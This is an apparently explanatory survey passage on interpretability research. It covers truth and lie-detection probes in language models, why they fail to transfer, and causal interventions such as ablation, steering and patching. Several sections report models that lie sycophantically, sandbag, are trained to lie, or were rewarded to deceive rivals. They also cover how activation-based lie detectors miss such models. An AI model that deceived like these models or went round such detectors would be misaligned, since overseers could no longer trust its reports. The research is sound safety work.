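### How researchers train and check a probe

The difference between two averages is the simplest way to find a direction. Many researchers use logistic regression instead. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, took the activations *h* at the full stop that ends each statement. Information in these models only flows forwards, so no earlier position can reflect the whole statement. They subtracted the average activations *m* and trained a direction *w* to give the probability that the statement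 is true:

*p*(true) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*w* · (*h* − *m*)))

The product *w* · (*h* − *m*) is a single number. A value of 0 gives a probability of 50%, 2 gives 88%, and −2 gives 12%. Training adjusts *w* so that true statements get higher probabilities and false statements get lower ones. The researchers then fix *w* and calculate the AUROC on statements not used in training. To test transfer, they apply the same *w* to statements from another domain.

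In Llama 3.1 8B, the model that Poulis and colleagues mainly used, *w* consists of 4,096 weights. A probe of that size can learn a good deal by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much. They worked with ELMo, an early language model, and with probes that assigned each word one of 45 parts of speech. In their control task, every word gets a randomly chosen label and keeps it wherever it occurs, so "dog" might always count as a preposition. ELMo cannot have encoded these labels, because the researchers drew them at random. A probe can only succeed by recognising each word and memorising its label. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity:

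| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes are about equally accurate on the real task, but the network's 97.3% is weaker evidence about ELMo because the network can memorise almost any labels. When Hewitt and Liang cut its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10, its selectivity rose to 16.6 and its accuracy hardly changed.

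A toxicity probe with high selectivity may still detect only whether a comment contains a swear word. To test for a suspected cue like this, researchers have to build it into the control. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for probes that predict which activations, copied from a model's written reasoning, will help it answer correctly without reasoning. Activations from early in the reasoning help more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting their position. For the control, the researchers shuffled the labels among activations from the same position, which left position as the only useful information. All 50 main probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 AUROC in one model and 0.263 in the other.

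### Truth probes and the word "not"

In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained truth probes on roughly 6,000 statements about six topics, including animals, companies and chemical elements. They trained each probe on five topics and tested it on the sixth. The probes were right 71% of the time, according to *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), compared with 53% for the model's own answers when the prompt included five solved examples.

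The topics changed in this test, but the sentences were nearly all affirmative. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt the probes for a larger model and found the drop in accuracy on negated sentences mentioned earlier. Their results for scientific facts show its pattern:

| Layer (of 60) | Plain facts | Negated facts, no negations from this set-up in training | Negated facts, after training on the plain facts and on negated statements about companies |
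|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 82.6% | 40.8% | 52.6% |
| 56 | 82.1% | 37.3% | 56.8% |
| 52 | 81.0% | 37.3% | 60.1% |

A probe that used no relevant information from negated sentences would be right about half the time. An accuracy of 37% means that it relied on a feature that tends to give the wrong answer for these sentences. One such feature would be whether the things named in a sentence are associated with each other. Paris is associated with France, so this feature gives the right answer for "Paris is in France" and the wrong one for "Paris is not in France". It also gives the wrong answer for "Paris is not in Australia", which is true even though Paris and Australia are not associated.

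Levinstein and Herrmann also tested a method by Burns and colleagues that needs no truth labels. The probe sees pairs made up of a sentence and its negation, and gives them the probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂. Training minimises

(1 − *p*₁ − *p*₂)² + min(*p*₁, *p*₂)²

The first term is smallest when the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second when one of them is close to 0. A probe can satisfy both by detecting either truth or the word "not". At the last layer, the trained probe gave sentences without a negation an average probability of 0.968 and negated sentences 0.035, although only about half of each were true. It was right 55% of the time. Burns and colleagues had often reported more than 80% accuracy with other models and longer texts, so the method can work in other settings.

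Bürger and colleagues explained the failures on negated sentences by proposing two directions instead of one. Let *t* be 1 for a true sentence and −1 for a false one, and let *s* be 1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negated one. In a simplified version of their account, the activations are

*h* = *t* · *G* + *t* · *s* · *P* + everything else

*G* is the general truth direction, which separates true from false in both kinds of sentence. *P* is the polarity direction, which separates them in affirmative sentences and does the reverse in negated ones. A probe trained only on affirmative sentences cannot tell the two apart, because *s* is always 1, so it learns roughly *G* + *P*. If the directions are at right angles, the part of its score that depends on truth is

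*t* · (|*G*|² + *s* · |*P*|²)

The two terms are added for affirmative sentences, but for negated sentences the second is subtracted from the first. If *P* is the longer of the two, the probe therefore ranks false negated sentences above true ones.

Training on both affirmative and negated sentences fixes this. If half the true sentences and half the false ones are negated, *P* does not help predict truth, so the fit has to rely on *G*. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the resulting probe, which fits one direction to truth and another to whether the sentence is negated, then predicts from the text's positions along both.

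### The same probe at different layers

Bürger and colleagues had analysed a single layer. Poulis and colleagues trained probes at all 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B, using statements such as "The city of Paris is in France". From layer 4 onwards, the probes were nearly perfect on new statements of this form. On negated statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC close to 0, meaning they systematically scored false statements as more likely to be true than true ones. Probes trained on the same examples in the middle layers also worked well on negated statements.

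The two directions account for this. At layer 7, the polarity direction explained about 38% of the variation related to truth and the general direction about 10%. At layer 12 each explained about 33%, and in later layers the general direction explained more. Bürger and colleagues had studied layer 12, so Poulis and colleagues regard the two-dimensional picture as a stage in the model's processing. A researcher who tested only layer 7 might have concluded that the model has no general representation of truth, even though one appears a few layers later.

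Poulis and colleagues then tested harder statements. At layer 25, the probe trained on single cities still worked for "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille", which a model can check as two separate facts. It did much worse with five cities to count. Even a probe trained on the two-city version scored only 0.57 on the five-city statements, compared with 0.82 for one trained on five-city statements.

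A probe trained on equations with one operation, such as 37 + 15 = 52, had an average AUROC of 0.96 on plain, negated and combined statements about cities, and 1.0 when the prompt first asked whether the statement was correct. Equations and statements about cities have little in common on the surface, so this transfer is good evidence of a shared direction. But probes trained on equations with two operations scored below 0.65 on equations with three.

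The model may not have worked out whether the long equations were true, so the results do not establish that their truth lies in a different direction. The false answers were within 10 of the right ones, so the model had to do the whole calculation before the full stop, without writing anything down. A person given half a second to check (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13 would also fail, even if she understood the concept of truth. With one of the prompts, even a probe trained on three-operation equations scored just 0.59 on others of the same type, as one would expect if the model had not worked out the answer. Poulis and colleagues did not check whether the model could do these calculations. This explanation fits the five-city statements less well, because a probe trained on them classified them fairly accurately. But those statements are also longer, and a probe trained on short ones may have relied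 on features that change with length.

An earlier study, *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), found a similar boundary. Truth directions transferred well to logical variations on simple statements but less well to trivia and exam questions, and transfer was better in more capable models. Poulis and colleagues suspect that the weaker transfer was due to the difficulty of the questions. The models they tested had at most 9 billion parameters, so the boundary may lie elsewhere in larger ones.

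### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, kept the statements simple and varied the kind of truth:

| Kind of truth | Example |
|---|---|
| Definitional | A triangle has three sides |
| Empirical | Water boils at 100°C at sea level |
| Logical | If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C |
| Fictional | Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor |
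| Ethical | I told the jury the correct information |

Five probes were each trained on a different kind of statement, using activations from a middle layer of Llama 3.3 70B. Every probe scored above 0.95 on new statements of the kind it was trained on and transferred well to the other four kinds.

Ying and colleagues also built two sets of lies. For sycophantic lying, the model first answered a science question without any context. A user who claimed expertise, such as a PhD in mathematics, then asked the same question and stated an answer. If the model abandoned its original answer for the user's, they counted this as a lie. For expectation-inverted lying, they prompted the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. A true statement then goes against what the user expects, so they counted true statements as lies. The probes trained on the five kinds of truth scored only about 0.55 on these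 two sets.

The score of 0.55 on expectation-inverted lying matches neither a perfect detector of literal truth, which would score 0 because the labels are reversed, nor a perfect detector of departures from the role, which would score 1. The result is therefore not a simple failure to detect truth. The sycophantic set is a fairer test of a lie detector, though a model that defers to a supposed expert may have changed its mind rather than lied. Instruction tuning and similar training seem partly responsible for the poor transfer. Probes for other kinds of truth scored 0.74 on sycophantic lying in two Llama models before this training, and 0.62 and 0.59 after it.

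A single probe trained on all the sets together did about as well on each as the best of the separate probes. Ying and colleagues conclude that general truth directions exist, and that earlier researchers were wrong to rule them out because probes failed to transfer. They are right that one set of weights works on all these sets. But the joint probe was trained on every domain it was tested on, and the direction it found may not correspond to any single feature in the model.

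A toy model with two activations shows why. In this model, true statements about cities produce (1, 0) and false ones (−1, 0), while honest answers to a flattering user produce (0, 1) and sycophantic ones (0, −1). A probe trained on cities learns the direction (1, 0) and scores every answer to the user 0, so its AUROC there is 0.5. A probe trained on both domains learns (1, 1) and classifies both perfectly, but only by adding two unrelated directions, since the model has no representation of truth in general.

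Ying and colleagues looked for general and specific directions separately. They trained a joint probe, removed its direction from the activations, trained another joint probe on what was left, and repeated this. The first five directions were accurate across the domains. The first had 85% accuracy on logical statements and 100% on a test about insider trading. They then removed the general directions and those shared by several domains, and trained probes on one domain at a time. These probes were accurate in their own domain and close to chance in the others. Ying and colleagues therefore propose a spectrum, with directions that work in all domains, in some, or in only one.

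They could also account for which probes transferred where. For a probe *w*ₐ from one domain and a probe *w*ᵦ from another, they calculated

similarity = *w*ₐᵀ Σ *w*ᵦ / √((*w*ₐᵀ Σ *w*ₐ)(*w*ᵦᵀ Σ *w*ᵦ))

where Σ records how the activations vary together on the test data from the second domain. This similarity predicted 98% of the variation in AUROC between pairs of domains (R² = 0.98). The ordinary angle between the probes predicted 56%, because it gives equal weight to all 8,192 dimensions of the activations, although the texts vary along fewer than 100.

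The formula gives the correlation between the scores that the two probes assign to the same test texts. If those scores are nearly the same and the second probe separates true from false, the first must do so too, so a close relationship between this correlation and transfer is expected. Calculating it requires a probe trained on labelled examples from the second domain, and researchers who have those examples could measure transfer directly. The formula therefore helps explain transfer, but it cannot predict how a probe will do in a domain without labels.

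### A direction that predicts but does not steer

Ying and colleagues also tested whether their directions affect a model's output. They steered Llama 3.1 8B by adding a direction to its computations as it processed 1,024 factual questions, then compared the probability of each correct answer with that of a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. The domain-specific directions raised the log of the correct-to-wrong probability ratio by 0.05 on average, increasing the ratio by about 5%. The domain-general direction lowered the log ratio by 0.07, reducing the ratio by about 7%. On questions where the model was already most confident, the log ratio changed by +0.10 and −0.11, respectively.

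The general direction thus predicts truth in every domain Ying and colleagues tried, but there is no evidence that the model uses it to answer questions. They suggest that it may be a sum of domain-specific directions, as in the toy example, and that only the domain-specific directions affect the output. They also point out that the questions were purely factual, while the general direction mixes in variation related to sycophancy. The direction for sycophantic lying alone lowered the ratio even more. The changes are small, and a direction that doesn't help with factual questions could still matter for another task.

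A poor steering result can also come from how researchers fit the probe. The fitted *w* may include components that correlate with the concept but barely affect later layers. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) restricted probes to the directions that most affect later layers. Steering improved substantially, and the probes detected the concepts almost as well as before.

*Rift* (Nyoma, 2026) reports a more extreme contrast between prediction and steering. A small Qwen model gave honest answers and lies about 12 facts in each of geography, science and history. A probe trained on any one of these subjects had an AUROC of 1 on the other two. However, every lie came from a prompt that invited the model to play a fiction game, and every honest answer came from a short, direct question. A probe that detected only the game prompt would therefore also have had an AUROC of 1 on any subject.

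Nyoma acknowledges this and ran a harder test, in which some lies came from a bluffing game with different wording. Probes trained on one kind of prompt in one model and tested on the other kind in a different model had an average AUROC of 0.821. The wording of the fiction game therefore does not fully explain the results. But both prompts ask the model to mislead someone, so the probe may be detecting the request instead of the lie.

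Steering honest answers along the lying direction seemed to work on all 8 test facts because the correct word disappeared from the output. But when Nyoma read the outputs, he found that the model had written "Harmony" instead of "Mercury" and "Snowfall" instead of "Everest". When success required a plausible false answer, steering worked on none of the 8 facts. Subtracting the direction from lies did not restore the correct answer in any of the 8 cases.

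### Deception in more realistic settings

Averages over several new domains can hide uneven transfer. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* tested five deception probes on two new datasets, and the best result on the two together was 0.722. Four of the five probes scored above 0.95 on one dataset, but none scored above 0.706 on the other. In both the training data and the dataset on which the probes did well, honest and deceptive examples contained identical answers and differed only in the instructions before them. In the other dataset, the content of the answer made it deceptive.

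Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of such instructions in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*. They trained 2,000 probes for Google's Gemma 2 9B by pairing the same facts with a prompt to be honest and a prompt to deceive. The wording of the two prompts explained 70.6% of the differences in performance, while the choices of layer and facts each explained less than 3%. Across ten datasets, the standard prompts gave an average AUROC of 0.689, and the best single alternative gave 0.721. Choosing the best prompts for each dataset gave 0.797, but this figure is optimistic because the researchers used the test results to choose them.

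Probes trained on the test datasets themselves scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. Such probes may use cues specific to one dataset, but the activations evidently differed between lies and honest answers in nearly every dataset, even though no single probe detected all the differences.

UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tested four lie detectors on 31 models with between 2 billion and 1 trillion parameters. All four were better at detecting lies elicited by a prompt when the model was more capable. But all the detectors that relied on activations or output probabilities did much worse on models that researchers had trained to lie.

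### Choosing better training data and better directions

A probe may fail in a new domain even though its training data contained a direction that would have worked there. Yoo and Skapars (2026) showed this with Llama 3.1 8B in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*. They trained probes on lies told in role-play and tested them on three other datasets, including one about a trader reporting on insider trading and one about sandbagging (underperforming on purpose).

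They first found the 100 directions along which the role-play activations varied most, then searched for a small subset that would transfer. They used labelled examples from the new dataset to choose the subset, but trained the probe's weights on the role-play data alone.

| Probe trained on role-play | Insider trading report | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| All activations | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| 19 directions chosen by a language model | 0.881 | 0.662 |
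| Best subset found with labels from the new dataset | 0.929 | 0.832 |

The successful subsets contained about 14 or 15 directions for these two datasets. The directions the ordinary probe weighted most heavily transferred no better than the full activations, so training on role-play had favoured features specific to role-play. For the middle row of the table, Yoo and Skapars gave a language model the texts at the two extremes of each direction and had it predict whether the contrast between them would carry over to other domains. This method required no data from the new domains and achieved 78% of the possible improvement on one dataset, but only 25% on the other. They did not test whether the probed model uses any of these directions.

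Bhandari, Harshith M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, changed the labels instead. A probe that learns to recognise correct answers to trivia questions may just be noticing that they tend to be shorter. Bhandari and colleagues therefore added the word "True" or "False" after each answer, and trained the probe to predict whether the added word was right:

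| Model's answer | Added word | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | True | Right |
| Correct | False | Wrong |
| Wrong | True | Wrong |
| Wrong | False | Right |

With equal numbers of each combination, the answer's length alone no longer helps, and neither does the added word alone. In tests of three small models on two new sets of questions, these probes beat ordinary ones in five of the six cases. With Gemma 2 2B, for example, the AUROC on one set rose from 0.654 to 0.745. On the original trivia questions, the ordinary probes did better for two of the three models, as one would expect if they were using cues specific to those questions.

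The new labels don't remove the length cue completely. These probes were small neural networks, which can combine two pieces of information, so a probe could still use length by learning that "True" is probably right after a short answer and "False" after a long one. Bhandari and colleagues mention this possibility but don't test it. These probes also used activations from a different position than the ordinary probes did, so the new labels may not be responsible for the whole improvement.

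### Interpreting failure and success

*The Truth Was Never Gone* used a simple game to show that a model's activations can still encode the truth when a truth probe scores below chance. In the game, the model reads a secret digit, 0 or 1, and should tell an ally the true digit and a rival the other one. With allies, the true digit and the answer the model should give are always the same, so a probe trained only on those conversations could be detecting either.

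A Gemma model had learned from rewards to deceive every rival. A probe trained on its conversations with allies had an average AUROC of 0.006 for truth in its conversations with rivals, while a probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations. The second probe had about twice as many training examples, which may have helped, but the activations clearly still encoded the digit. However, the prompt stated the digit, so the probe may have detected a copy of it rather than anything the model had concluded.

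Before taking a failed transfer as evidence that a model has no general direction for the property, researchers would need to try other layers, check that the model can answer the questions at all, and train on data in which the likely cues don't always match the property. Even then, they would only have ruled out the directions that their method can find.

A success in a new domain is more informative if that domain separates the property from the cue. The city probes from the middle layers work on negated sentences, so they cannot be relying only on whether Paris and France go together. Their success shows that one direction carries information about truth in both kinds of sentence, but not that the model uses that direction. Levinstein and Herrmann compare a probe to someone whose uncle is always wrong about share prices. She can make excellent forecasts by reversing his tips, even though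 he doesn't believe those forecasts or use them when he buys shares.

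## Interventions that test what the model uses

Harding's condition on use requires interventions on a model's activations. An intervention may change the output by damaging something else, or leave it unchanged because the model has the same information in another place.

### Three ways to change activations

Suppose a model's activations at each position are only two numbers. After it reads "The children", they are (3, 4). A probe has shown that the first number is positive after plural nouns and negative after singular ones. A researcher wants to know whether the model uses this number to choose between "wave" and "waves".

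In an ablation, she removes the information by setting the first number to 0, which gives (0, 4). A real probe's direction *w* usually involves many numbers at once, and Barez and colleagues give the general formula:

*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *w* / |*w*|²) *w*

The model then finishes its computation with the new activations *h*′. If it no longer prefers "wave", it needed something that she removed.

In steering, she adds a direction *v*, multiplied by a strength *α*:

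*h*′ = *h* + *αv*

With *v* = (−1, 0) and *α* = 5, the activations become (−2, 4). If "waves" is now the more probable verb, the direction can influence which verb the model predicts.

In activation patching, the researcher copies activations from one run of the model into another. The model's activations were (−3, 1) when it read "The child", so she changes the current activations from (3, 4) to (−3, 4). If the model now prefers "waves", the copied number carries information that the model can use. She doesn't have to choose how much to change the activation, because the −3 comes from the model. However, the model may never have produced −3 and 4 together.

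An intervention that changes the output proves little by itself, because almost any large change to the activations will have some effect. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend making equally large changes to random components for comparison and checking how much the intervention affects unrelated behaviour.

### Removing parts of speech from BERT

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used ablation to test whether BERT needs the grammatical information that probes find in it. They trained a probe to read a property, such as a word's part of speech, from the activations BERT uses to predict words. They removed the directions the probe relied on, trained a new probe on what was left, and repeated this until a probe could do no better than always guessing the most common label. Then they had BERT predict words from the altered activations. For comparison, they ran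 the same test with an equal number of random directions removed instead.

| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal (always guessing the commonest label) | Word accuracy before | Word accuracy after | Word accuracy after removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation, such as subject or object | 76.0% (11.4%) | 94.1% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 types | 89.5% (13.2%) | 94.1% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
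| Part of speech, 12 types | 92.3% (31.8%) | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name, such as person or place | 93.5% (86.1%) | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% (58.5%) | 94.0% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes predicted fairly accurately where phrases start and end, but BERT did no worse without this information. Across the six properties, a probe's accuracy was almost unrelated to how much removing the property hurt BERT's performance (a rank correlation of 0.085), though six is a small number for estimating a correlation.

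The word accuracy is so high because BERT could see the word it had to output. Elazar and colleagues also ran the test with the word hidden, and BERT's accuracy was then 57.7%. Removing information about where phrases end reduced it to 56.2%, while removing random directions reduced it only to 57.3%. The information seems to help slightly when BERT has to guess a word from its context, which the easier task alone would not have shown.

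The drop to 7.1% for grammatical relations looks dramatic, but BERT has only 768 activations at each position, and the method had removed 738 directions. Random removal did nearly as much damage. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the test with two more precise methods. One, mean projection, removes a single direction for each label, namely the difference between the average activations for that label and the average for all the others. The other, LEACE, provably removes everything that a linear probe could use. Their results for the 45 parts of speech were:

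| Method | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | Word accuracy after removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated probes, as in the original study | 765 | 14.6% | 4.9% |
| Mean projection | 45 | 65.4% | 93.9% |
| LEACE | 45 | 71.0% | 94.0% |

With the original method, random removal lowered accuracy even more than removing part-of-speech information, so the drop was not evidence that BERT uses parts of speech. The precise methods do provide that evidence, although the effect is much smaller than Elazar and colleagues had reported. Accuracy recovered fully when Dobrzeniecka and colleagues restored the correct labels and retrained BERT's output layer. Most of the lost accuracy was on function words such as "the" and "and", while accuracy on verbs did not change.

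They did not repeat the test for the starts and ends of phrases. But the original method's main fault was removing too much, so its finding that BERT can do without this information is still credible for the task with visible words. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may already have used the information in earlier layers.

### Editing the board in Othello-GPT

The most convincing interventions change a model's answer to one the researchers predicted in advance, because damage to the model alone is unlikely to produce that answer. The best-known example uses Othello-GPT, a small network trained on lists of Othello moves. Two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then become the player's. The lists include neither the board nor the rules,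 yet more than 99% of the moves Othello-GPT predicts are legal, according to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025).

The network might have learned statistical patterns in the lists, or it might keep track of the board. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) tested this by training probes to predict the state of every square from the activations, then changing the activations until the probes predicted a board that differed in one square.

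Suppose the player to move has a disc on A1, the opponent has one on B1, and C1 is empty. The player may play C1 because this traps the disc on B1. If the researchers edit B1 so that it belongs to the player, C1 is no longer legal (unless the move traps discs in another direction). The edit may also make another move legal, such as B3 if the opponent has a disc on B2. After such edits, Othello-GPT predicted moves that were legal on the edited board, even though the moves in its input still led to the original board.

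Beckmann and Queloz compare this to a crow that overhears a game and starts calling out legal moves. Near its perch, someone finds two kinds of seeds laid out in a grid that matches the board. She rearranges a few seeds, and the crow calls out a move that is legal only in the new arrangement. It would be hard to deny that the crow was using the seeds to choose its moves.

The early probes were small neural networks because linear probes had trouble reading whether a disc was black or white. *Agentic Large Language Models* explains that linear probes succeeded once researchers labelled the discs "mine" and "yours" from the perspective of the player to move. The players alternate, so a direction that separates "mine" from "yours" gives the right colours on black's turns and the reverse on white's turns. Truth probes failed on negated sentences for much the same reason. Adding the "mine" and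 "yours" directions to the activations, or subtracting them, also changed the predicted moves as expected.

Later work suggests that the model does much of its board tracking with many local rules. One such rule might be that when a player with a disc on A1 places another on C1, an opponent's disc on B1 changes sides. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* looks for individual neurons that follow such rules. With enough of these rules, a model would track most games correctly without any general procedure for capturing discs.

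This doesn't undermine the result of the edits, which change the board after the network has worked it out. They show that later computations use the board, whatever method produced it. Othello-GPT therefore has an internal board that affects its predictions, but we can't conclude that it has a single mechanism for the concept of capture. The network also has only one task, so although the board influences the legality of many moves, nobody can ask Othello-GPT who is winning or have it explain a move.

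### Two groups of attention heads for "antonym"

Researchers can test whether the same internal state in a language model matters when the format of a question changes. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, did this for seven relations between words, including antonyms, synonyms and causes. Each prompt gave a few solved examples of a relation, then a new word for the model to apply it to. The questions were open-ended in English, open-ended in another language, or multiple-choice in English.

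They wanted to find out which attention heads were responsible for the answers. An attention head is a component that brings information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. Their patching experiment used pairs of prompts like these:

- a clean prompt: hot → cold, big → small, clean → ?
- a corrupted prompt: house → cold, eagle → small, clean → ?

The corrupted prompt no longer shows that the task is about antonyms. Opiełka and colleagues recorded each head's average output on clean prompts and copied it into the run on a corrupted prompt, one head at a time. A head's effect is how much this raises the probability of the correct answer:

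effect = *p*("dirty" with the head's output replaced) − *p*("dirty" without the replacement)

The heads with the largest effects drive the model's performance on these tasks. Adding up their outputs gives what researchers call a function vector.

Opiełka and colleagues also looked for heads that represent a relation in the same way in every format. They compared each head's outputs on 1,050 prompts and gave the head a high score if prompts about the same relation produced similar outputs, whatever the format. They then added up the outputs of the highest-scoring heads to get a concept vector.

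If models answered these questions using a format-independent idea of "antonym", one would expect many of the same heads at the top of both rankings. There was little overlap:

| Model | Heads in both top 20s | Heads in both top 100s | Overlap of two random lists of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | 28 | about 10 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0 | 6 | about 2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4 | 39 | about 13 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 1 | 13 | about 2 |

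The last column is calculated from the number of heads in each model. Llama 3.1 70B has 5,120, so two random lists of 100 heads would share about 2 on average (100 × 100 / 5,120). The two rankings are therefore related in all four models, and in the smaller models they overlap considerably. But the heads that matter most for the answers are mostly different from the ones that represent the relation most consistently.

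Opiełka and colleagues then tested what the two vectors do when added to a model's activations. In one case, Llama 3.1 70B saw some English antonyms, then some translations from English into French, and finally the word "salty". Without steering, it gave a probability of 49% to "sa", the beginning of the French translation "salé", and only 2% to "sweet". The researchers steered it towards antonyms with vectors taken from prompts in each of the three formats. The table shows which continuations gained the most probability, in percentage points:

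| Format of the prompts that supplied the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended, English | "sweet" +56 | "sweet" +49 |
| Open-ended, French | "su" +31, "dou" +27 | "sweet" +54 |
| Multiple-choice, English | opening bracket +53 | "sweet" +35 |

The pieces "su" and "dou" begin "sucré" and "doux", French for "sugary" and "sweet", so the function vector from French prompts conveyed something like "give the antonym in French". The function vector from multiple-choice prompts mainly made the model write a bracket, because the answers in those prompts were letters in brackets. The concept vector led to "sweet" every time.

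Over many prompts, function vectors had larger effects when the formats matched, while concept vectors had smaller but more consistent effects across formats. Concept vectors taken from English prompts even made the model more likely to give the Spanish antonym when the test prompt was in Spanish. It seems that these vectors strengthen the instruction to give an antonym and the rest of the prompt determines the language.

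The format-independent representation can therefore affect the model's output, but there is less evidence that models normally rely on it. The best results came from multiplying the vectors by 10 or 15, depending on the model. Concept vectors also had almost no effect when the prompt contained no examples, so they can apparently strengthen a task that the model has already recognised but can't start one. An earlier paper, *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2025), found that the concept vector sometimes represented the right relation even when the model's answer was wrong. It found no format-independent vector for "previous" and "next", relations that models also had trouble generalising from familiar lists, such as the days of the week, to unfamiliar sequences.

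The function vectors may be more abstract than their directions suggest. Vectors from open-ended and multiple-choice prompts are nearly at right angles, which Opiełka and colleagues take as evidence that they encode the format as well as the relation. But when the researchers copied a head's output from multiple-choice prompts into open-ended English ones, the most effective head raised the probability of the correct answer by an average of 23 percentage points. Later layers can evidently use that head's output from either format, even though the outputs differ. Copying in the opposite direction raised the probability by only 2 points, so this test provides little evidence about which heads matter for multiple-choice questions.

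Opiełka and colleagues suggest that the concept heads may detect the relation and pass it on to the function heads, which produce the answer, or that they may be a backup with little influence as long as the function heads are working. If the concept heads passed on the relation, patching one of them should have helped the model answer, and it didn't. But a head that works only in combination with others would also show no effect when patched alone. A better test would disable all the main concept heads together on ordinary prompts, both with the function heads working and with them disabled.

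### Features behind a toxicity score

In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) similarly asked whether the computations that make toxicity readable in Google's small model Gemma-2-2B are the same ones that determine what the model writes next.

They first trained a probe for toxicity. They then used a substitute network that expresses much of the model's computation as combinations of features, similar to those of a sparse autoencoder. This allowed them to trace any number the model computes back to the features that contributed to it. For each prompt, they traced the probe's score and, separately, the score of the most likely next token. They kept only the features responsible for most of each effect. Some features contributed only to the probe's score, some only to the next token, and some to both. Palit and colleagues removed each group in turn, and did the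 same with a probe for truth:

| Features removed | Toxicity score | Next token changed | Truth score | Next token changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 102.5 | – | 41.9 | – |
| Those for the probe only | 41.3 | 0% | 29.8 | 25% |
| Those for the next token only | 101.8 | 100% | 41.8 | 100% |
| Those for both | 36.5 | 38% | 2.9 | 67% |

For toxicity, removing the features that only the probe depended on cut the probe's score by more than half without changing the next token in any prompt. Removing the features that only the next token depended on changed that token every time but barely changed the probe's score. Palit and colleagues conclude that the model uses separable means to represent a concept and to generate text.

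The separation is partly a result of how the groups were chosen. Features with a large estimated influence on the next token were excluded from the probe-only group, so it is unsurprising that removing this group did not change the next token. The experiment is useful because it confirms that the estimates were good, but it would be more surprising if the two groups had accounted for nearly everything.

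Removing the shared features reduced the score by more than removing the features specific to the toxicity probe, although there were slightly fewer of them (about 166 against 190). For truth, removing the shared features eliminated 93% of the score and changed the next token in two thirds of the prompts. Much of what makes these properties readable therefore also affects what the model writes. The results for truth are hard to reconcile with a clean separation between features that predict a property and features the model uses, since removing even the probe-only features changed a quarter of the next tokens.

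The toxicity probe may also have been detecting offensive words rather than toxicity in general. Two features from the model's first layer explained much of the variation in the probe's score. One responded to insults about people's mental abilities and the other to swear words and slurs. The training data paired toxic sentences with polite versions of them, so a probe could do well by detecting such words. Removing these features may have removed a cue for toxicity and left any more general representation of it in place.

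Even if the probe did measure toxicity, the next token is a poor test of whether the model uses it. Suppose a model reads an abusive comment followed by "was posted on". The next word is probably "the" or the name of a website, as it would be after a friendly comment. Toxicity does affect whether a moderator deletes the comment, but that decision would come later in the text. Palit and colleagues also counted only changes in which token was most likely, so a fall in that token's probability from 90% to 50% would count as no change.

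### Spare copies and extreme values

An unchanged output can also mean that the model has a spare copy of the information. Suppose two groups of activations both record that a noun is plural, and the model needs only one of them to choose the right verb. Removing either group alone has no effect, so a researcher who tested them separately would wrongly conclude that the model uses neither. Barez and colleagues give this as a reason why an ablation with no effect does not prove that the model does not use the information. Repeated removal, as in Elazar and colleagues' experiment, deals with copies in the activations under test but not with copies at other positions or layers.

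An intervention can also easily target the wrong place. *Language Unalignability* (Hsieh and Lian, 2026) studied how nine models process Yami, a language spoken on an island off Taiwan. The activations grouped Yami with related languages and with others that have little training text. But intervening on neurons that seemed specific to particular languages worked no better than intervening on random neurons. Hsieh and Lian conclude only that this intervention could not make use of that grouping.

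Strong steering, as with the Golden Gate Bridge feature, can push activations far outside their usual range. This also limits what we can learn from concept vectors multiplied by 10. Patching is safer because the copied values come from a real run, but Barez and colleagues warn that even copied activations can be abnormal in their new context.

Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, avoid large changes by calculating how sensitive a model's predictions are to tiny ones. The gradient of the prediction error shows which small changes to the activations would affect the error most. Wang and colleagues measure what share of the squared gradient lies in the directions that a probe uses, and compare it with the share expected for random directions:

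engagement = log₂(observed share / (*k* / *d*))

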